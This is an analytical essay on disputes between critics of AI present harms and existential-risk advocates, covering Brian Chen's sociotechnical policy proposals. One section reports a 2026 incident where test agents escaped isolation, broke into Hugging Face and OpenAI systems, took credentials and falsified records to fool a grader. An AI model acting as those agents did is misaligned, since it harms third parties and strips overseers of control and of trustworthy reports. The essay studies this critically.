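*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks down the argument that existential risk distracts from present harms and finds gaps between its premises. One premise is that talk of existential risk increased hype and investment in AI. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then caused the fear. The paper agrees more with critics that executives could well distract from present harms by opposing regulation while offering to regulate themselves. But companies in many industries make the same offer without any fear of extinction, so blaming that fear requires further argument.

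Jan Brauner and Alan Chan, researchers who helped draft a 2023 statement on extinction risk and collect signatures for it, offer the most constructive reply. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), they argue that present and future harms share root causes. Developers do not know how to make systems reliably behave as intended, and competition rewards those who release them too early. In one of their examples, a hospital algorithm meant to direct care to the patients who needed it most used past spending as a measure of need. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients, the algorithm underestimated how sick they were. A far more capable system pursuing a slightly wrong goal would cause the same problem on a larger scale.

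They propose independent audits, human oversight of critical decisions, more public funding for research on safety and social impact, and democratic control over the supply of computing power and data. Democratic control would take some power over AI away from companies, which is closer to structural change than Chen expected from the safety community.

Brauner and Chan's argument covers systems that fail to do what their owners want, but they say much less about systems that succeed, such as warehouse software that tracks workers exactly as the employer intended. Haven had told the Senate that an AI system can be perfectly aligned with a bad purpose. The agendas therefore overlap only partly, and Brauner and Chan acknowledge that the two kinds of work sometimes differ.

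Some also argue that present harms make catastrophe more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) proposes that existing systems could worsen other existential risks by damaging society and politics. Müller and Spielkamp describe one such path, in which rights violations weaken democracies, which then cannot coordinate against larger threats. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* gives the more direct example of a flawed and not very intelligent system that could kill millions if connected to nuclear weapons. These arguments give people who fear extinction reasons to care about present harms. But they are no better proven than the risks the letter called speculative, and Müller and Spielkamp say theirs needs empirical research.

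### The break-in at Hugging Face

In December 2023, Haven treated a machine that "finds and attacks vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure" as a thought experiment. In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI found and attacked vulnerabilities at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident made Haven's scenario much less hypothetical, although the target was not critical infrastructure such as a power grid.

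The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to measure what they could do, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and agents stuck on those tasks did most of the damage. They found that they could use a system for installing software to leave each other messages and to reach the internet.

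METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what followed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor from the nonprofit Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours the agents had worked out how to compute the hidden strings without breaking into anything, but they believed a grader would also check their method. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the grading worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's grader did not check their method, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

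Some agents recognized that they were exceeding their instructions. One reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but might help reach the goal. The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained credentials and some private data. They then turned to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI's security team noticed on July 19.

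The incident supports a central part of the existential-risk argument, because the agents sought access, credentials and allies for a goal as trivial as a passing grade. OpenAI lost control of them for a time. It called the incident a "warning shot" and acknowledged that the agents had taken dangerous actions "that no human directed."

The incident does not show that such agents could cause extinction. People stopped the agents once they noticed, and the agents depended throughout on computers that OpenAI could switch off. To threaten humanity, a system would have to keep running against its owners' will and gain the means to do enormous physical harm, and the incident did not test whether the agents could do either. METR's investigation did not cover whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. Scientific American reported that the disclosed damage was limited, although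 Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told the magazine that "real damages" had become possible.

The incident also weakens the letter's claim about evergreen methods. An auditor checking a tenant-screening tool for bias can assume the tool is not trying to deceive the auditor. These agents studied how to falsify the record of their own actions, and METR found successful falsifications, all small in scale, in about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined. The agents were trying to mislead an automated grader, not people, but they altered records that people would read. The harm also took place during testing, with a model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a rule that applied only to finished products would have missed it.

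However, the break-in does not fit the division between existing and imagined harms. Hugging Face was a victim, and so was a customer of the cloud company Modal, whose computing environment the agents also accessed, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anyone who wants policy to begin with documented harms now has to include loss of control, even if they consider extinction far-fetched.

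The failure also had partly human causes. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen agents posting messages and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not grasp what this meant, and the company restarted the tests. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes its title from the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that complex, tightly connected systems make almost inevitable. The letter's signatories had urged NIST to study human factors like these through a sociotechnical approach, which treats a technology and the people and institutions around it as one system. They wrote that in cybersecurity, understanding human behavior and institutional norms could matter as much as testing for technical flaws.

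## What Chen would have governments do instead

Chen proposed a program for government before he wrote either the essay or the letter. In May 2023 the White House science office asked the public what the country's priorities for AI should be. Chen and two colleagues, Sorelle Friedler and Serena Oduro, replied on July 7 in Data & Society's *Response to the White House OSTP Request for Information on National Priorities* (2023). They urged the government to decide what purposes AI should serve, as well as to make it safer.

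### Risks and certain harms

Chen, Friedler and Oduro use "risk" to mean the probability that a system will do something wrong, such as unjustly denying someone a benefit. They argue that other harms are closer to certain and will persist however carefully a company manages its risks. Their examples are the electricity that large language models consume and the models' dependence on data labelers in badly paid, insecure jobs.

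Suppose an agency uses software to screen 50,000 benefit claims, and the software wrongly rejects 1 percent of them (the numbers are only an illustration):

50,000 × 0.01 = 500

Chen does not accept audits as a substitute for structural change, because some harms remain however accurate a system becomes. If an agency uses software to check the claims of 50,000 people on benefits, better testing might cut the error rate to 0.1 percent, so that only 50 people wrongly lose their benefits. But if the agency also requires every claimant to hand over bank records for the software, all 50,000 still lose that privacy. The agency can prevent this only by collecting less data or by not using the software.

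The distinction is sound, but the examples fit it badly. Chen and his colleagues describe both harms as "intrinsic to the technology itself," yet low pay comes from a contract, and they propose better contracts in the same comment. The distinction also doesn't settle whether present harms should come before existential risk, because a small chance of an enormous loss can still outweigh a certain but limited one. Chen and his colleagues don't claim otherwise, and they don't discuss extinction in their argument.

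### The six proposals

The comment asks the White House to do six things:

1. Apply the protections in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights across the federal government.
2. Choose social goals first, and support AI only where it can help reach them.
3. Ban uses of AI that do too much harm.
4. Limit job losses and improve the jobs of the people who label data and correct AI systems.
5. Pay for computer science education and for research on how technology works in society.
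6. Work with Congress on AI legislation.

The first proposal includes the civil-rights measures. Chen and his colleagues wanted rules that would bind all agencies, with no exception for law enforcement, and affect who could receive federal grants. Agencies that already enforce civil-rights laws would use their existing powers against discriminatory software.

They also wanted each agency to add bias tests and impact assessments to the inventory of AI systems it publishes every year. The existing inventories had serious gaps. The Justice Department had left out a tool for assessing the risk posed by federal prisoners, although its own research institute had found racial bias in it. The Department of Homeland Security had left out the facial recognition in an app for asylum seekers, which worked poorly for Black applicants.

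They propose two bans as examples. One would stop police from using software that claims to detect emotions from a person's face or voice. The comment says such software will probably never work, and that if it did, it would threaten freedom of thought. The second reason is stronger, since a vendor could answer the first with better test results. The other ban would stop anyone from making constant surveillance a condition of meeting basic needs. The Blueprint had already said that continuous monitoring should not limit people's access to work, housing or education, but it had no legal force.

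For the second proposal, the comment suggests using AI to help prevent cancer deaths and protect crops from global warming. It says the government should not support using AI for goals that AI cannot plausibly help achieve.

The proposals on jobs are less convincing. Chen and his colleagues would require a doctor's opinion for any medical decision and give a hiring manager the final say over any ranking of candidates. They expect this to protect the public and save jobs. But a manager who has to approve hundreds of rankings a day may simply accept the software's ranking, so the rule would also have to guarantee enough time to disagree. In the comment, Chen and his colleagues also criticize the treatment of low-wage data workers overseas, then propose to turn that work into "good, well-paying American jobs." That would help Americans, but the overseas workers could lose their income.

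### Three questions about a technology

Chen relies on the sociotechnical approach to find harms that a test of the software would miss. In *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, Chen and Metcalf trace the idea to a British coal mine after the Second World War. The owner had bought large machines that should have increased each miner's output, but the miners were unhappy and worked more slowly.

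Researchers from the Tavistock Institute found that output had fallen because the new machines, which needed many people at once, broke up the miners' small, stable teams. Those teams had earned money by the weight of coal they dug and had taken pride in competing with each other. The researchers concluded that to restore output, the owner had to treat the machinery and the miners' social life as a single system.

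Chen and Metcalf want policymakers to ask three questions about any technology:

- What are the systems around it?
- What problem can it actually solve?
- What power inequalities are at play?

Their example of monitoring in home care shows how to apply the questions, although tracking a phone and recording a list of tasks doesn't require advanced AI. In 2016 Congress required home health aides paid through Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, to use an app that records where they are and what they do. The companies selling the technology promised it would reduce wasted time, and many federal policymakers hoped it would reduce fraud.

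The first question would have led lawmakers to look at how aides work. Congress had said the system should be "minimally burdensome," but federal agencies gave the states little guidance, and some states chose intrusive designs. The app suited an organization with central managers but not programs in which people direct their own care.

On the second question, the app could record a visit, but much of an aide's work does not divide into separate tasks. Sitting with a frightened patient, for example, may look like idleness in the log. The app also could not fix a care system that was already short of money.

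The third question is who could accuse whom. Most aides are low-paid women of color, and lawmakers had introduced the app partly because they suspected fraud. Aides told a Data & Society researcher that they felt watched and, in some cases, treated like criminals. Even if an audit had found that the app recorded every location correctly, the aides would have had the same complaint. Chen and Metcalf argue that policymakers should have consulted patients and considered whether to use a surveillance app at all. But they give no figures on fraud, so readers can't tell from the case whether the app achieved what Congress wanted.

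The approach can also explain why a system succeeds. Duke University Hospital used machine learning to help its staff recognize sepsis, a deadly condition that is hard to diagnose. The designers had planned around doctors' judgment, but nurses and technicians did most of the work of operating the system and interpreting its warnings. The system helped patients because the staff changed their routines and found new ways to communicate. A hospital that bought the same software without training its nurses might get much worse results.

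A third case supports Chen's suspicion of safety measures that ignore power. To stop GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT's model, from producing toxic language, OpenAI needed labeled examples of such language. It hired a contractor whose poorly paid workers in Kenya read descriptions of sexual abuse and violence, and this work harmed them while making the model safer for users.

Chen and Metcalf, in *Answering Three Sociotechnical Questions*, give recommendations for each question.

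| Question | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| What are the systems around the technology? | Evaluate AI in real use as well as auditing it; fund research on its wider effects; hire people trained to study social behavior |
| What problem can it actually solve? | Stop using AI that does not work in practice; ban it where the stakes are too high; guarantee an appeal to a person |
| What power inequalities are at play? | Protect workers' right to organize; restrict surveillance by employers; collect less data; require companies to explain their systems |

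Chen and Metcalf would ban AI from deciding who gets public benefits and from the criminal legal system, however accurate it is. These bans go further than those of 2023, when Chen asked only for call-center staff to handle benefits decisions. The stricter rule would prevent unjust denials by software, but it could also stop an agency from using software to approve simple claims faster. People also make biased and slow decisions, so the case for a total ban depends on comparing their decisions with software's, which Chen and Metcalf do not do.

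### The Senate's AI roadmap

Chen soon had a chance to apply the approach to a roadmap for AI legislation, which Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three other senators published on May 15, 2024. The senators suggested that Senate committees consider capability-based regulation, which depends on what a model can do or on a proxy such as the computation used to train it. They also recommended technical tests, auditing standards and rewards for people who find flaws.

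Two weeks later, in *Why AI Policy Needs a Sociotechnical Perspective*, Chen (2024) conceded that there was "strictly speaking, nothing objectionable" in these ideas, but he objected to what the senators had left out. He argued that older and simpler technologies can do the same harm as advanced ones, because much of the harm comes from working conditions and from who makes the decisions. No rule based on computing power would have applied to the home-care app, for example.

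Chen also thought the senators trusted the industry's promises too readily. They expected AI to transform medicine but paid little attention to the healthcare workers who would have to make it useful. Chen questioned their assumption that powerful technology inevitably replaces workers, and wanted them to focus on surveillance and overwork instead of "tilting at the windmills of automation." This was a change of emphasis from 2023, when he and his colleagues wrote that AI "stands to displace many workers." He may be right that bad working conditions are the more urgent problem, but a government that addressed only those would be unprepared if AI did replace many workers.

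### Dangers that grow with capability

The best objection to Chen is that some dangers increase with a model's abilities, whatever institution surrounds it. Suppose a new model can break into a company's network without human help, which the previous model always failed to do. Even if the developer, its customers and the law have not changed, a criminal who gets hold of the new model can do far more damage.

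Chen advised policymakers to take advanced technical specifications "with a grain of salt." That is poor advice in this case, because a government that ignored capability might not learn what such a model can do until someone has used it.

Chen could reply that the damage would still depend largely on policy, including how a model is deployed, who may use it, what safeguards it has, whether companies monitor their networks, and whether the law makes someone pay for the damage. The same skills that help a criminal break in can also help a security team find and repair the weakness first. A capability test can still warn officials about a model, and nothing in the sociotechnical approach rules out such a test. Chen and Metcalf describe their method as a complement to technical analysis.

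This reply works only while people control the model. Chen and Metcalf accept that even a system in a laboratory is sociotechnical, but they focus on what happens after deployment. Their approach would therefore miss a failure during testing, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

Safety researchers have also adopted sociotechnical language. Chen and Metcalf cite Britain's AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, which wanted "sociotechnical infrastructure" for understanding and governing advanced AI. They also cite OpenAI's 2023 announcement of a team to control superintelligent systems and a 2024 paper by Usman Anwar and colleagues on unsolved problems in alignment. The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson go further, arguing that only a sociotechnical approach can limit the present and potential dangers of advanced AI.

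A laboratory can use the word without committing to much, and Chen and Metcalf complain that people in industry use it loosely. But these examples make it harder to present the approach as an alternative to AI safety. Chen and Metcalf list "the risk of catastrophic injury to humanity" among the negative effects of AI, alongside harm to workers, marginalized groups and the environment. They do not call the catastrophic risk imaginary, and they object to purely technical solutions to any of these problems.

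### From AI systems to state power

In 2025 Chen turned from how governments should judge AI systems to how governments and large companies use their power. The first dispute was over a ban on state regulation of AI that Congress was considering. Supporters said the ban would keep rules consistent and give Congress time to write national ones, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025). The proposal quickly gained momentum but failed that summer.

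Chen and Oduro (2025), in *There's No Reason to Ban State AI Regulation*, argued that a ban would hold back innovation, weaken protections for workers and consumers, and give technology companies more market power. They wanted states to remain free to act on discrimination in government programs, algorithms that set rents, and fake intimate images. Their summary of the case does not mention existential risk, but people who worry about extinction also had reason to oppose the ban, because a broad one might have made it harder for states to bring their 2026 lawsuits against OpenAI.

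That September, Chen and Janet Haven attacked Senator Ted Cruz's bill to create an AI "sandbox," which relaxes rules for companies testing new products. They called it a "liability shield for the tech industry," according to Data & Society's *Brian J. Chen*. The objection follows from Chen's view of accountability, since a company that doesn't have to answer for harm has less reason to prevent it.

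Chen then took up foreign policy in *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), an essay for Phenomenal World. President Trump had let the chipmaker Nvidia resume selling some AI chips to China, against the advice of national security experts. Chen attributes the decision to a conflict between two groups that usually cooperate. Security officials wanted to keep the chips from a rival, while technology companies wanted new customers. Both described their goals as the national interest.

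Chen expects poorer countries to gain little from either the United States or China. China became a technological power partly by learning from foreign technology and building its own companies. Both countries now offer others rented access to AI platforms, and a government that builds its public services on them will find it expensive to switch. Chen would rather countries share research, investment and the rewards.

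Chen barely discusses existential risk in the essay, but he does call the industry's hopes of "superintelligence" "likely vaporware," meaning a product that companies advertise and never deliver. He offers no technical argument for this and relies instead on the lack of strong evidence that AI brings economic benefits. Poor sales are weak evidence about what a model can do, and weaker still about what its successors will do, so they do not justify Chen's confidence. His criticism of the chip trade does not depend on that prediction and would matter more if AI became far more powerful.

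*The Big AI State* (January 2026) gave Chen's fullest account of what he means by structural change. In it he argued that the Trump administration was intervening heavily on behalf of the AI industry, though many people described its policy as deregulation. It was offering federal land and financial help for data centers, promoting American AI abroad, and buying shares in companies that supply chips and minerals. Nelson, who held senior posts in Biden's science office, made a similar point at *One Year Later* (2026), a Data & Society discussion that Chen moderated. She argued that the administration was steering AI with tools that people don't usually call regulation.

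Chen objects that the public takes on financial risk without getting a share of control. The government agreed to invest $8.9 billion for 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel, but took no seats on its board. It also paid $400 million for 15 percent of MP Materials, a mining company, and promised to buy the output of a new magnet factory for ten years at double the market price. It did bar MP Materials from buying back its own shares, which encourages the company to invest the money instead.

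Chen wants the government to use the same power for workers and the public, arguing that the demand should "not be to retreat from state power, but to redirect it." A government that owns shares in a company could insist on board seats, a veto over some decisions, representation for workers, and commitments on climate and labor. Chen also asks whether whole sectors should become public utilities.

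These proposals would change who controls AI companies, but a government that owns part of a company profits from its growth and so may be reluctant to regulate it. A president could also use the shares to reward friends and punish critics. Chen raises this second problem, asking how public companies could avoid partisan influence, but doesn't answer the question.

*The Big AI State* never mentions existential risk, although its proposals could affect it. A public director with a veto could stop a company from training a model that nobody knows how to control, but could also push the company to build it faster if the government's main aim were to stay ahead of China.
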